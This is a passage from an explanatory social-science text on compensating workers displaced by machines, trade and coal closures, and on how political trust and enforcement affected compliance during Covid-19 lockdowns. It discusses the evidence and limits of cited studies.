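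The soil comparison implies that each extra recorded machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots, while the simpler analysis gave less than 0.4. The higher figure is hard to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. It is probably inflated partly because the records missed most of the machines. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had published advertisements mentioning one. If the records included one machine in nine, the effect of a single machine falls to about 0.7 riots. The soil comparison is therefore good evidence that machines caused riots, but it doesn't reliably measure how many.

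Labourers who had other ways to earn a living seem to have rioted less. The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where people could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which poor families had kept animals. Neither comparison used the soil method, so other differences between the parishes could explain the results.

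Voth told the American Economic Association that governments should support people who lose their jobs to machines, because unrest otherwise becomes much more likely. That is plausible, but we can't test it with evidence from the riots. England already had a system of poor relief, which was under strain by 1830, and nobody offered a share of the farmers' gains to some parishes but not others. The 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas where riots had occurred, but the published article omits that claim.

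### The British pit closures of 1984–85

In March 1984 the National Coal Board, the state company that ran Britain's mines, announced plans to close about 20 pits and cut about 20,000 jobs. Most of the country's miners went on strike, and many stayed out for a year. Police made more than 11,000 arrests. The strike ended in March 1985 without an agreement, and the closures went ahead.

The board did offer the miners compensation. Younger men could get £1,000 for each year they had worked, so a 40-year-old who had started at 20 could leave with £20,000, or roughly two years' pay. Many miners took the money once the strike was lost. Their union had argued that a man who sold his job was also selling his son's, since many pit villages had little other work. Paying each miner did not help the teenagers who would have become miners or the shops that depended on miners' wages.

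The miners also had reason to distrust what the board told them. Their leader, Arthur Scargill, said the board secretly planned to close more than 70 pits, which the board and the government denied. Cabinet papers released in 2014 record that the board's chairman told ministers in September 1983 that he planned to close 75 pits over three years. Most miners in Nottinghamshire, whose pits seemed safer from closure, worked through the strike. In October 1992 the government announced that it would close 31 of the 50 pits still open, including several in Nottinghamshire.

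A better offer might not have prevented the strike. Scargill opposed closing any pit just because it lost money, and many Conservatives wanted to break the power of a union that had helped bring down their government in 1974. The union's refusal to hold a national ballot also divided the miners. Still, the strike shows that a large and genuine cash offer can fail when people have no say in the plan and do not believe what they are told about it.

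### Machines on the docks

Dockworkers on the American West Coast negotiated before the machines arrived. In the 1950s their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, enforced rules that slowed cargo handling. Some required more men than a job needed, and others made dockworkers unload and restack goods that had arrived ready to lift. Employers wanted to drop the rules and bring in new equipment. The union's leader, Harry Bridges, concluded that the union could delay the machines but not stop them, and that it should sell the rules while employers would still pay for them.

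Under the 1960 agreement, employers could change working methods and introduce machines. In return, they paid about $29 million over several years into a fund for the dockers. A docker with 25 years' service could retire at 62 on $220 a month until he was 65, or work until 65 and collect the same total, $7,920, as a lump sum. Employers promised not to lay off any fully registered docker because of the machines. If machines left these dockers short of work, the fund would top up their earnings to the equivalent of 35 hours a week.

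The deal avoided much of the commitment problem. Employers paid in year by year as they changed the work, and they still needed the dockers to load ships. If the employers had stopped paying, the union could have closed every port on the coast. Unlike the miners in the example above, the dockers kept their leverage after they consented.

Dockers were also lucky, because trade grew so fast that the fund never had to pay the earnings guarantee. In 1966 the union and employers divided about $13 million of unused money among the men. With less trade, the same machines would have strained the fund far more.

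The deal mainly protected older and fully registered men. Dockers with a lower grade of registration had no pay guarantee, and some younger men felt that their elders had sold jobs that should have gone to them. Discontent grew as shipping containers spread, and in 1971 the union began its first coast-wide strike in more than 20 years. The settlement included a stronger pay guarantee that also covered the lower grade. Even a successful agreement on mechanisation may need renegotiating when the machines improve.

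Dockers on the East and Gulf coasts chose instead to limit automation in 2025. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, had gone on strike for three days in October 2024 and won a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years. It then held out for limits on automation. The contract its members approved in February 2025, by a vote of almost 99 per cent, bans fully automated equipment but lets employers introduce some partly automated machines if they meet conditions on staffing.

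The two agreements do not show that dockers had come to value money less, because the East Coast union had enough leverage to win both a large pay rise and limits on machines. Nobody learned what price its members would have accepted for full automation. Members could also see that some terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had already automated much of their work, which the union used as a warning. The 1960 agreement brought the gains from machines sooner and gave dockers a share. The 2025 contract protects existing jobs until 2030 but makes shippers and their customers pay for slower automation.

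### Germany's slow closures

Germany took 60 years to close the coal mines of the Ruhr, its largest industrial region. Nearly half a million people worked in the mines in the mid-1950s, before cheap oil and imported coal made them unprofitable. The last mine closed in December 2018. Unions held half the seats on the mining companies' supervisory boards, so they helped decide which pits would close and when. Underground miners could retire from about the age of 50, and younger men moved to other pits or retrained. The companies made very few compulsory redundancies.

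Closing the mines in stages gave the promise some credibility, because the government still had to deal with the remaining miners and their union. But subsidies to German coal came to well over €100 billion and kept mines open for decades after they had stopped being competitive. The Ruhr's miners were much better protected than Britain's, but their grandchildren still faced a shortage of jobs. The region did not fully recover, even though the state built universities there, and unemployment in former mining cities such as Gelsenkirchen is still among the highest in Germany.

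In 2018 the German government set up a commission to plan the end of coal-fired power and of mining lignite, a soft brown coal. Its 28 voting members came from unions, companies, environmental groups, universities and the coal regions. All but one voted for a plan to end coal power by 2038 at the latest, and the government promised the regions up to €40 billion. The lignite industry directly employed about 20,000 people at the time, so the promise was worth up to about €2 million a job, although most of the money was for railways, research institutes and other public projects.

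Taking part in the commission did not guarantee its members what they had agreed to. In January 2020 several of them accused the government of breaking the compromise by keeping some plants open too long. A few months later a new coal plant, Datteln 4, opened against the commission's advice. This time the complaint came mostly from the environmental side, which had accepted a later end date than it wanted in exchange for early closures.

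The plan did not obviously win over voters in the coal regions. In the state elections of September 2019, Alternative for Germany, a far-right party that opposed the phase-out, came first in much of Lusatia, the main lignite region in the east. The party was also strong in eastern areas without coal, so its success does not show that the plan failed. Measuring the effect of such a plan requires comparing places that had one with similar places that did not.

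### Spain's agreement with its coal miners

Spain's coal industry employed close to 100,000 people in the mid-20th century, but fewer than 1,700 by 2017. It depended on subsidies, and a 2010 European Union decision required uncompetitive mines that received state aid to close by the end of 2018. A Socialist government took office in June 2018 and spent six weeks negotiating with the unions, the mining companies and the provinces. On 24 October they agreed to close 28 mines by the end of 2019, and the government promised €250 million in support and investment for 2019 to 2027.

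Miners could retire early if they were over 48 or had worked for 25 years. Younger miners received €10,000 plus 35 days' pay for every year of service. A 40-year-old with 15 years of service would get €10,000 plus about 17 months' pay, and access to retraining. According to industriAll Europe's *Just Transition Agreement* (2025), the deal also created a labour pool for affected workers. The municipalities would get money for new businesses and for restoring the land around the mines.

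Parliament had approved the measures by late January 2019, and the prime minister called an election for 28 April. Bolet, Green and González-Eguino (2023), in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, compared the Socialists' results in 108 mining municipalities with those in 416 others in the same three provinces. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in vote share in mining municipalities − change in vote share in the others

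If the Socialists gained 8 points in the other municipalities and 9.8 points in the mining ones, the estimated effect would be 1.8 points. Mining areas had long voted more heavily for the Socialists, but subtracting one gain from the other removes any gap that stays the same from one election to the next. The method works only if the Socialist vote would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, and the two had moved in parallel in the four elections from 2008 to 2016.

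The estimated effect was 1.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 3.1). The Socialists gained slightly more in places closer to the mines. Even a small gain is striking because voters usually punish a government for local job losses. Bolet and colleagues cite a study which found that the governing party lost 1.6 points in Spanish municipalities where companies had moved jobs abroad.

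People voted before the deadline for closing the mines and before the government had spent most of the money. The result therefore shows how they responded to a promise of compensation, but gives little evidence of whether the compensation was enough. The Socialists were the party most likely to keep that promise, since they had negotiated it and the main opposition party had abstained when parliament approved it. Some voters may have supported them to protect the deal rather than to reward them for it.

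Bolet and colleagues found no sign that the Socialists gained more where more residents were miners, so payments to individuals probably do not explain the gain. They suggest that the unions made the difference by supporting the agreement and explaining it at local meetings. In Asturias, where more miners belonged to a union, the Socialists' gain was about 1.7 points larger than in the other two provinces. But this compares only one province with two, so something else distinctive about Asturias in 2019 could explain the difference. Interviews with 11 negotiators and observers provide more direct evidence, though people who negotiate an agreement tend to think well of it.

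Spain's success may be hard to repeat with a larger or healthier industry. The mines were already in trouble, so the government could present itself as helping with a closure that others had made likely. The promised €250 million came to about €149,000 for each of the 1,677 miners and subcontractors who stood to lose their jobs. The same amount for each of the 1.5 to 2 million American jobs lost to Chinese competition would total €220 billion to €300 billion.

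Coal's share of Spain's electricity fell from 14.3 per cent in 2018 to 2.8 per cent in 2022, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*. Those figures do not show how the former miners or their towns have fared.

### American trade adjustment assistance

The United States has a much longer record of promising compensation. In 1962, when President John F. Kennedy wanted to cut tariffs, he offered income support and retraining to workers who lost their jobs to imports. The programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, helped him win union support. Equitable Growth reports that officials received 26 applications in its first six years and approved none of them. Congress had made the rules very strict, and officials interpreted them even more strictly.

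By then the tariffs had fallen and the unions had less to bargain with, much as the example of the miners would predict. Congress relaxed the rules in 1974, when it wanted support for another trade law, and about 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. President Ronald Reagan then reduced the benefits. Officials had approved 81 per cent of applications in 1980, but approved less than 15 per cent in the next two years. The programme, which union members came to call "burial insurance", expanded again during later trade debates, but Congress let it lapse in 2022.

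Where the aid did arrive, it seems to have reduced the political damage. Margalit (2011), in *Costly Jobs*, used applications to the programme to identify where workers had lost jobs to foreign competition, then compared these losses with presidential election results. Voters punished the president's party more for these losses than for job losses with other causes. But between 2000 and 2004 the punishment was smaller in areas where the government had approved aid for a larger share of the affected workers.

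Approval was not random, so places that received more aid may have differed in other ways. Margalit ruled out one alternative explanation, that officials had rejected more applications from Democratic areas. Equitable Growth also cites Ritchie and You, who found that Donald Trump did slightly worse in 2016 in counties with higher approval rates.

Slow payment can undo some of this benefit. The law gave officials 40 days to decide on an application, but in 2009 they took 153 days on average. *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration* (Balcazar and Lee, 2025) reports that some investigators were habitually much slower than others. The office assigned cases mainly to whoever was free, so it was largely chance whether a county got a slow investigator. In the quarter of counties with the strongest unions, about 100 days of extra delay raised the Republican share of the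 2016 presidential vote by around 3 percentage points.

The effect was similar whether officials eventually approved or rejected the applications. Balcazar and Lee think union members heard about the delays from one another and concluded that the government could not protect them. So unions may have spread good news about compensation in Spain and bad news in the United States.

Aid can also lose a government votes by drawing attention to the harm. *Electoral Rewards and Punishments for Trade Compensation* finds that, from 1990 to 2007, the programme reduced the governing party's vote in regions that trade had hardly affected. People there may have learned from the payments that imports were destroying jobs. This could help explain why politicians often promise compensation and then spend little on it.

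The larger failure was that most people who needed help never got it. Between 2004 and 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, but fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Those who took part did better than the programme's reputation suggests. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose applications were assigned by chance to lenient or strict investigators, and found that retraining raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. An earlier government-funded evaluation found a net loss to society of almost $54,000 per participant, but it followed people for only four years, during a deep recession, and could not use chance assignment to compare workers.

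### What money does not replace

A redundancy payment can cover lost wages and a pension can cover the years before retirement, but neither keeps a town's school open or gives a former miner the standing he had at work. Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley (2022), in *Creating Climate Coalitions*, surveyed people in the United States and India about whom they wanted to compensate. The survey described a policy that would raise energy bills and put fossil fuel workers out of work, then asked each person to divide the money the policy raised among four uses.

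Americans in general gave 34 per cent of the money to green energy, 29 per cent to equal rebates for everyone and 22 per cent to workers who would lose their jobs. People in coal-mining regions gave those workers 35 per cent. In India, the public gave workers 26 per cent and people in coal regions gave them 32 per cent. Even people with no link to coal were willing to spend a fair amount on its workers. But the exercise made everyone spend the money on something, so it does not show how many people would accept higher bills to fund compensation.

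Respondents also said whether the government should pay only the people who lost their jobs or the whole community around them. The table shows the percentage of Americans who preferred to pay communities.

| | Coal regions | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Works in fossil fuels, or lives with someone who does | 52 | 37 |
| Has no such link | 61 | 58 |

Shopkeepers in a mining town have an interest in payments to the community, because miners who are paid individually may leave and stop buying from them. About half of the coal-region households with fossil fuel jobs preferred payments to the community, even though miners would seem to gain more from payments to themselves. Gaikwad and colleagues attribute this to a shared identity. When they asked people to explain their choices, 32 per cent in American coal regions mentioned things like families, schools or earlier generations, compared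 with 4 per cent nationally. One wrote that becoming a miner "was ingrained into our culture".

Self-interest could still be part of the explanation. A miner who owns a house in a declining town will struggle to sell it, so investment in the town protects his savings too. The groups with fossil fuel jobs were also small (194 people in coal regions and 253 in the national sample), so the true gap between them could be much smaller or larger than 15 points.

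Community spending can replace some of what a place loses, if new employers come. It is less clear whether government spending can replace lost status. A former miner who finds work in a warehouse may earn as much as before and still feel that he has lost standing. A docker who receives a full week's pay for staying at home may feel the same. This may be one reason the East Coast dockers wanted to keep the work itself as well as get a higher wage.

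Giving workers a say in the decision costs much less than either. Union and company negotiators in Spain told Bolet and colleagues that the government wanted to close the mines sooner than the negotiators would have liked. They signed anyway, and said they respected the minister for being open about the date from the start. This fits Tyler's view that people can accept an unwelcome decision if they think officials reached it fairly. British miners, by contrast, were told there was no closure plan when there was one. But the Spanish negotiators also won pensions, redundancy pay and investment, which they called crucial to their agreement. Nobody has tested whether honesty and a say in the decision would have been enough with less money.

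## Trust in the authorities during the pandemic lockdowns

Spain's coal miners had to judge whether the government would keep a promise that ran until 2027. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments asked whole populations to trust them at a few days' notice. A café owner who closed in March 2020 had to depend on officials who knew more than she did, because she could not check how fast the virus was spreading, whether closing cafés would slow it, or whether help with the rent would arrive.

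Political trust is the willingness to rely on politicians and public bodies without being able to monitor or control them. It differs from legitimacy, since a café owner may think ministers are incompetent and still accept their right to close her café. Political scientists expect trust to matter most when a policy requires sacrifices and its results are uncertain, because people then use their opinion of the government as a shortcut for judging the policy.

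### Movement in European regions

Bargain and Aminjonov tested this early in the pandemic, in *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19* (2020). They used Google phone location data to track movement in 233 regions of 19 European countries from mid-February to early April 2020. They measured trust in each region as the share of people who trusted politicians more than the national average. The trust data came from a 2016 survey, so governments' handling of the pandemic could not have affected them.

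Before the lockdowns, people in high-trust and low-trust regions moved around in much the same way. From mid-March, movement fell further in the high-trust regions. The estimates imply that visits to shops and places of recreation would fall by 0.7 to 1 percentage point more in a region where 51 per cent of people have above-average trust than in one where 41 per cent do.

The gap was widest where the rules were strictest. There was no clear gap in trips to supermarkets and pharmacies, which most lockdowns allowed. Both patterns suggest that trust affected how people responded to the rules, rather than how much they liked going out.

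Differences in the kinds of jobs people did could still explain the gap. Office workers can stay at home more easily than factory workers, so if trust in politicians is also higher in regions with more office workers, movement there would fall further whatever people thought of the government. Bargain and Aminjonov adjusted for unemployment and population density, but not for types of job. Some regions also had much worse outbreaks than others, but they had figures for Covid-19 deaths only by country. They instead adjusted for how often people in each region searched online for news of Covid-19 deaths, which barely changed the result.

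### Infections in 177 countries

A larger study, *Pandemic Preparedness and COVID-19* (Adolph, Bang-Jensen and colleagues, 2022), compared infection rates, rather than movement, across 177 countries up to September 2021. Before the pandemic, experts had scored countries on their preparedness, but those scores had no meaningful link with infection rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption.

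Down To Earth's *Greater trust in government, people could have reduced COVID-19 caseload, fatality rate* reports a study's estimate that infections worldwide could have been 12.9 per cent lower if every country had had at least as much trust in government as Denmark. The same calculation for trust in other people gave a reduction of about 40 per cent. That fits Levi's emphasis on fellow citizens as well as the government.

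Both figures are valid only if the whole link is causal, which is unlikely. Countries differ in more ways than researchers can adjust for, and income, altitude and the seasons also affected infection rates. Competent governments probably earn more trust and run better testing programmes, so infections could be lower in high-trust countries even if trust had no effect on behaviour. Measured trust may also be too high in authoritarian countries, where people may be afraid to tell an interviewer that they distrust the government.

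### Which kind of trust mattered

Surveys of individuals avoid some of these problems because they can compare people who live under the same government. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) combined 67 studies, with nearly 1.5 million observations in all. The table shows how strongly political trust correlated with four outcomes.

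| Outcome | Correlation with political trust | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with restrictions | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| Vaccination, or willingness to have it | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.12 |
| Seeing Covid-19 as risky or serious | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.12 |

Trust in the authorities is weakly linked to compliance with lockdown rules, about half as strongly as trust is linked to support for climate policies. If people's answers about trust and compliance both followed bell curves, a person with above-median trust would have about a 53 or 54 per cent chance of above-median compliance. Trust predicted belief in conspiracy theories better than it predicted compliance.

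The results also depended on which authority people trusted. Trust in the government had a correlation of 0.12 with compliance and 0.07 with vaccination. For trust in public health authorities, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.18. This would make sense if people judge each measure by how much they trust the body that seems responsible for it, since governments ordered lockdowns and health authorities vouched for vaccines.

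Trust in a particular leader had no clear link with compliance. *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance in COVID-19 Prevention* found that people who trusted national and local institutions were more likely to wear masks and keep their distance, while trust in national political leaders made no such difference. In the United States, people who trusted President Donald Trump complied less than others. Trump often played down the virus, so people who trusted him had less reason to take precautions. Trust makes people more likely to follow a leader's advice, which increases compliance only if the leader supports the measure.

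Almost all of these studies relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, and most took place in Europe or North America. Outside those regions, trust had no clear link with compliance, and none of the results came from Africa. Some of the correlation may also come from compliance increasing trust, because people who have stayed at home for weeks have a motive to believe that the government was right to ask. Devine and colleagues think this is less likely than trust increasing compliance, but they cannot confirm it with their data. In *Does Political Trust Matter?* (2024), Devine reviewed research on trust and many other kinds of political behaviour, and found that 77 per cent of the data came from surveys that compared people at a single point in time.

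In the spring of 2020, trust in government rose in many countries, even in Britain, where it had been at a record low. Political scientists call this a rally round the flag, and they have seen it in earlier crises, when people turned to their leaders after a sudden shock. Some researchers think the lockdowns caused the rise, while others think rising deaths did. If frightened people both trusted the government more and stayed at home more, fear could explain part of the link between trust and compliance in those months.

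### Dominic Cummings's journey

In May 2020, the public learned that the British prime minister's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, had travelled during lockdown. This was the nearest thing to an experiment in which a government loses the public's trust, since researchers cannot ethically cause such a loss themselves.

On 27 March, four days after the lockdown began, Cummings drove about 260 miles from London to his family's estate in Durham with his wife, who had suspected Covid-19, and their young son. On 12 April the family also made a 60-mile round trip to the nearby town of Barnard Castle. The Guardian and the Daily Mirror published the story on 22 May. Three days later, Cummings said at a televised press conference that he had wanted to be near relatives who could look after his son. He denied breaking the rules and did not resign. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, supported him.

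Others had resigned after newspapers caught them breaking lockdown rules. Catherine Calderwood, Scotland's chief medical officer, resigned in April 2020 after two trips to her second home. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist who advised the UK government, stepped down from its scientific advisory group after a woman visited him at home.

*The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) measured how the Cummings story affected confidence in government. It used a large pandemic survey that was already running when the story broke, so it did not rely on people's memories of how they had felt before. The analysis covered 220,755 responses from 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales between 24 April and 11 June. Respondents rated their confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic from 1 (none) to 7 (complete). People in Scotland and Wales rated their own governments, and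 neither Johnson nor Cummings worked for those.

Confidence in England fell by 0.4 points between 21 and 25 May, according to City A.M.'s *Dominic Cummings' lockdown trip harmed confidence in Covid-19 response*. The steepest fall came around the press conference. There was no similar drop in Scotland or Wales. People in England also remained just as confident in the health service and in their access to food and medicine, so they had not become more pessimistic in general.

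Confidence had been steady or rising slightly for about two weeks before the story, so the sudden fall is hard to attribute to anything else. It is less clear how long the effect lasted. Confidence had not recovered by mid-June, but this may partly be because England was lifting restrictions faster than Scotland and Wales. Confidence had already fallen once when Johnson announced those plans on 10 May. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre suggested that the affair was a "last straw" in a country where trust was already lower and people in big houses with gardens seemed to be making the rules for everyone else.

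The comparison also cannot show whether a quick resignation would have prevented the damage. It starts on 24 April, nearly three weeks after Calderwood resigned. Ferguson resigned during the period, in May, but he was an outside scientist, not the prime minister's chief adviser, so his case is a poor guide to what would have happened if Cummings had resigned.

### The effect on behaviour

A fall in confidence matters for a lockdown mainly if it leads people to break the rules. Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright found that adherence was declining everywhere before 22 May, and that the gap between England and the other two nations widened over the next three weeks. But the rules were also diverging. People in England could already exercise outdoors as much as they liked, and many may have felt that the lockdown was nearly over.

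Other evidence has the same problem. In *Has there been a "Cummings effect" on lockdown compliance?* (2020), Calcea reported that driving and walking increased sharply while the story was in the news, but warned that a causal link was hard to prove. Cummings's press conference fell on a public holiday, in an unusually sunny month. *Compliance with the first UK covid-19 lockdown* shows that reported non-compliance had been rising since late March, along with the temperature, and that it jumped when Johnson announced the reopening plan on 10 May, 12 days before the news of Cummings's trip broke.

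The effect on behaviour would probably have been hard to detect anyway. Suppose the standard deviation of the confidence ratings was 2 points, so that a fall of 0.4 points was 0.2 standard deviations. Even if the whole correlation of 0.12 between trust in government and compliance were causal, compliance would fall by only 0.2 × 0.12, or 0.024 standard deviations, and the weather could easily have had a larger effect.

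The affair may also have made some people less likely to comply and others more likely. Jackson, Bradford and colleagues (2020), in *Public compliance and COVID-19*, surveyed about 1,000 people in ten British cities in early June. Of those who had heard the story, 84 per cent thought Cummings's actions were unjustified and 68 per cent said they felt angry. People who thought it was acceptable to bend the rules when they needed to also tended to think that people in power bent the rules, and they were less likely to keep their distance from others. But people who were angry with Cummings were more likely to do so.

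*Social norms, social identities and the COVID‐19 pandemic* explains this through group identity. Someone who sees Cummings as one of their own may take his trip as a sign that people like them can travel, while someone who sees him as an outsider may stick to the rules partly to be different from him.

This is plausible, but the survey does not show that anger made people more careful. People who had gone months without seeing their parents had the most reason to be angry with Cummings, so their compliance may have caused their anger. Similarly, people who have already broken the rules may take comfort in believing that everyone does. The survey does show that angry people had not given up on the rules. In early June, 90 per cent of respondents still said they often or very often kept two metres from friends and family outside their household.

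The Cummings affair is therefore good evidence that leaders can quickly lose public confidence by appearing to exempt themselves from the rules, but weak evidence that the public then stops complying. Levi's theory predicts that people will withdraw their consent if they think others are not doing their share, but most people in Britain could see their neighbours still doing theirs.

### Clear rules and fair treatment

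If Tyler is right, fair treatment should also have helped during the lockdowns. *COVID-19 Conspiracies, Trust in Authorities, and Duty to Comply with Social Distancing* used an Australian survey to compare several possible influences on trust in the government during the first eight months of the pandemic. The table shows the difference in trust, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each influence when the others are held constant.

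| What people believed | Difference in trust in government |
|---|---|
| The government's response was effective | 0.45 |
| The police treated people fairly | 0.16 |
| The government was heavy-handed | −0.16 |
| The measures threatened their freedom | −0.17 |
| Rule-breakers were likely to face a penalty | 0.06 |

Fair treatment by the police mattered, but results seem to have mattered more, much as competence did in Levi and colleagues' interviews in Africa. In both studies, people answered all the questions in one interview, so those who already liked the government may have rated it highly on everything.

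Clear rules can also help people who already want to comply. In the British cities, 87 per cent of respondents agreed that making social distancing a legal requirement had clarified what they should and should not do. Those who agreed also tended to report more compliance. Jackson and colleagues found that a belief in obeying the law did not predict compliance with the strict lockdown of April and May, but did predict it in June, when people were less sure whom they could meet. They suggest that people fall back on their general respect for the law when the rules are harder to follow, which would mean that compliance with simple rules depends less on that respect.

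### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

The British government set up a public inquiry into its handling of the pandemic, chaired by Heather Hallett, a former judge. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), her report on political decisions, Hallett concluded that leaders must follow the rules they impose and deal quickly with colleagues who appear to break them. She described a series of apparent breaches, including parties at 10 Downing Street that newspapers first reported in November 2021. The police referred 126 cases for fines, and those fined included the prime minister, Boris Johnson, and his finance minister, Rishi Sunak.

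In her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, Hallett said that rule-breaking had caused "huge distress" and undermined public confidence. Nathoo reports in *Alleged government rule-breaking 'undermined public confidence'* that the inquiry also concluded it had increased the risk of people ignoring the rules. The evidence that confidence fell is much stronger than the evidence that behaviour changed, although the inquiry's point about risk is reasonable.

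Rule-breaking by leaders can also damage cooperation between rival parties, as it did in Northern Ireland. In June 2020 Michelle O'Neill, the deputy first minister, attended a large funeral for a prominent Irish republican. Arlene Foster, the first minister from the rival unionist side, then refused to hold joint press conferences with her. The health department took over the briefings, so the public no longer saw leaders of both communities asking for the same sacrifice.

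That October, another minister said that transmission was about six times higher in nationalist areas than in unionist ones. The chief medical officer told the inquiry that he had no evidence that one community was following the rules better than the other, and had never advised that it was. Such a claim could weaken compliance even among people who trusted the government, by leading them to believe that others were not doing their share.

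The inquiry found deeper failures that the public could not see at the time. Hallett described a "toxic and chaotic" culture at the centre of the British government and a prime minister who kept changing his mind. Johnson announced England's second lockdown on 31 October 2020, six weeks after advisers had first recommended new restrictions. She also found the first lockdown came too late. Modelling suggested that starting it a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020, or 48 per cent of those in the first wave.

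Yet public confidence in the government had risen as that lockdown began, just as ministers were making one of their most damaging mistakes. High trust therefore doesn't show that a government deserves it, and it may reduce the pressure on ministers to act. Devine and colleagues cite research which found that governments in high-trust countries were slower to impose strict measures, relying on recommendations instead, and that this led to more deaths.

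According to *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), UK Covid-19 Inquiry chair Heather Hallett thought the early message to stay at home worked well because it was simple, though it also discouraged some people from seeking medical help. Later regulations were often too complicated for the public to understand or the police to enforce. Her 19 recommendations include clearer laws and guidance and more power for parliament to scrutinise emergency measures.

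### Compliance from fear

Trust can also make people less careful. Someone who is confident that the hospitals will cope may feel safe enough to visit friends, while someone who expects the government to fail may decide to protect himself. Trusting people were more likely to believe official warnings, but they may also have been more likely to believe that the government had the pandemic under control, which could be why trust had almost no overall link with how risky people thought Covid-19 was.

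*How confidence in health care systems affects mobility and compliance* (Chan, Brumpton and colleagues, 2020) looked for this pattern in phone location data from 621 regions in 38 European countries. Where people had little confidence in the health service, they began staying at home sooner, but the response levelled off earlier and faded faster than in places with high confidence. Once governments ordered people to stay at home, movement fell further where confidence was high.

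Bargain and Aminjonov found no sign that people in low-trust regions stayed home more when the rules were mild. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different kinds of trust. People who doubt that a hospital could save them have a strong reason to avoid infection, but those who think politicians are dishonest may have no such reason and may even doubt the politicians' warnings.

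Distrust is more dangerous when it is directed at the authorities themselves. *Distrustful Complacency and the COVID‐19 Vaccine* cites research from Liberia during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, which found that people who distrusted the government were less likely to follow public health rules. Ebola was far deadlier than Covid-19, so fear of a disease does not always make up for a lack of trust.

### Whether a government can build trust in time

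The European results suggest that much of the trust that matters in an emergency exists before it begins. People's opinions of politicians in 2016 helped predict their behaviour in 2020, and regional differences in trust can last for generations. The early rally increased trust in governments, but ministers could not have counted on it or known how long it would last.

Attempts to create trust quickly have had little success. In *How Political and Social Trust Can Impact Social Distancing Practices During COVID-19*, a message meant to raise political trust made no difference to social distancing among British participants who had little such trust. A single message is a weak test, since a government can do much more to build trust. Bargain and Aminjonov mention research suggesting that effective action against Ebola increased trust in the authorities. But a government has to act before it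 can show that its action worked, so this trust may come too late for the first restrictions.

A government that lacks trust can ask a more trusted body to speak for it. The evidence on vaccination suggests that health authorities are a good choice to give medical advice, though they seem to have less influence over compliance with restrictions. The government can also give people ways to check its claims, as Japan did in 2011 by showing how close electricity demand was to the limit. And it can apply the rules to its own members, which takes little effort and helps it keep the trust it has.

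Movement fell sharply during the lockdowns even in European regions where trust in the authorities was low, and trust made only a small difference. But people there were also afraid of a disease that was filling hospitals. A government that wants to act before the harm is visible cannot count on fear to make people comply, so it will probably depend more on the trust it has already earned.

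## Enforcement, voluntary cooperation and the means to comply

A government that cannot rely on fear or trust can still threaten people with penalties. A fine makes breaking a rule more expensive, but it also changes how people feel about following the rule, and can make them either more or less willing to do so.

### Two opposite effects of a penalty

Economists study the first effect with public goods experiments. Each player can put money into a fund that benefits everyone, or keep it and still share in the fund. When nobody can punish free-riders, players usually contribute a fair amount at first, then give less as they see others giving nothing. Many players are conditional cooperators, so a penalty can keep them contributing by assuring them that others will too. Penalties play the same role in Levi's theory.

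The second effect is control aversion, or being less willing to do something when it is enforced than when it is voluntary. *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (Schmelz, 2020) reviews three possible reasons. An order can suggest that the government does not trust its citizens. It can also stop people from thinking about what they owe others, because the government has already decided for them. And some people resent losing the choice.

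The two effects can combine. Suppose a government asks 100 people to stay at home. Thirty will comply whatever happens, 50 will comply if they expect at least 45 people to do so, and the last 20 will comply only under a penalty.

Without a penalty, the number of people who comply depends on what the 50 expect. If they expect only 30 people to comply, they go out, and only 30 comply. If they expect 80 to comply, they stay in, and 80 do. Both outcomes are stable because each confirms what the 50 expected.

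If a penalty makes the last 20 people comply, the number of certain compliers rises from 30 to 50, which is enough to convince the other 50 to comply too. But if the penalty also annoys 10 of the original 30 so much that they go out and risk the fine, only 40 people are certain to comply, and the other 50 won't comply unless they already expected most people to.

| Situation | Certain to comply | Do the other 50 join? | Total |
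|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, people expect few to comply | 30 | No | 30 |
| No penalty, people expect most to comply | 30 | Yes | 80 |
| Penalty that drives nobody away | 50 | Yes | 100 |
| Penalty that drives away 10, starting from 30 | 40 | No | 40 |
| Penalty that drives away 10, starting from 80 | 40 | Yes | 90 |

Losing the same ten people does far more damage when compliance is low to begin with. If the penalty had driven away only five people instead of ten, it would still have tipped everyone else into complying. No government knows its numbers this precisely, so it could easily misjudge which case it is in.

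### How Germans felt about enforced measures

The German evidence suggests that control aversion is common. For *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, Schmelz and Bowles (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 3,306 Germans in April 2022. They asked each person about a voluntary and an enforced version of the same measure. For example, people rated how far they would agree to do without a car in city centres if the government strongly recommended it but left it voluntary, and how far they would agree if the government banned cars there and checked compliance. Answers ran from 0 (not at all) to 4 (fully).

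The survey covered five climate measures, and about 60 per cent of the sample also answered questions about five Covid-19 measures, such as masks and vaccination. Schmelz and Bowles call the gap between the two versions the cost of control:

cost of control = average agreement if voluntary − average agreement if enforced

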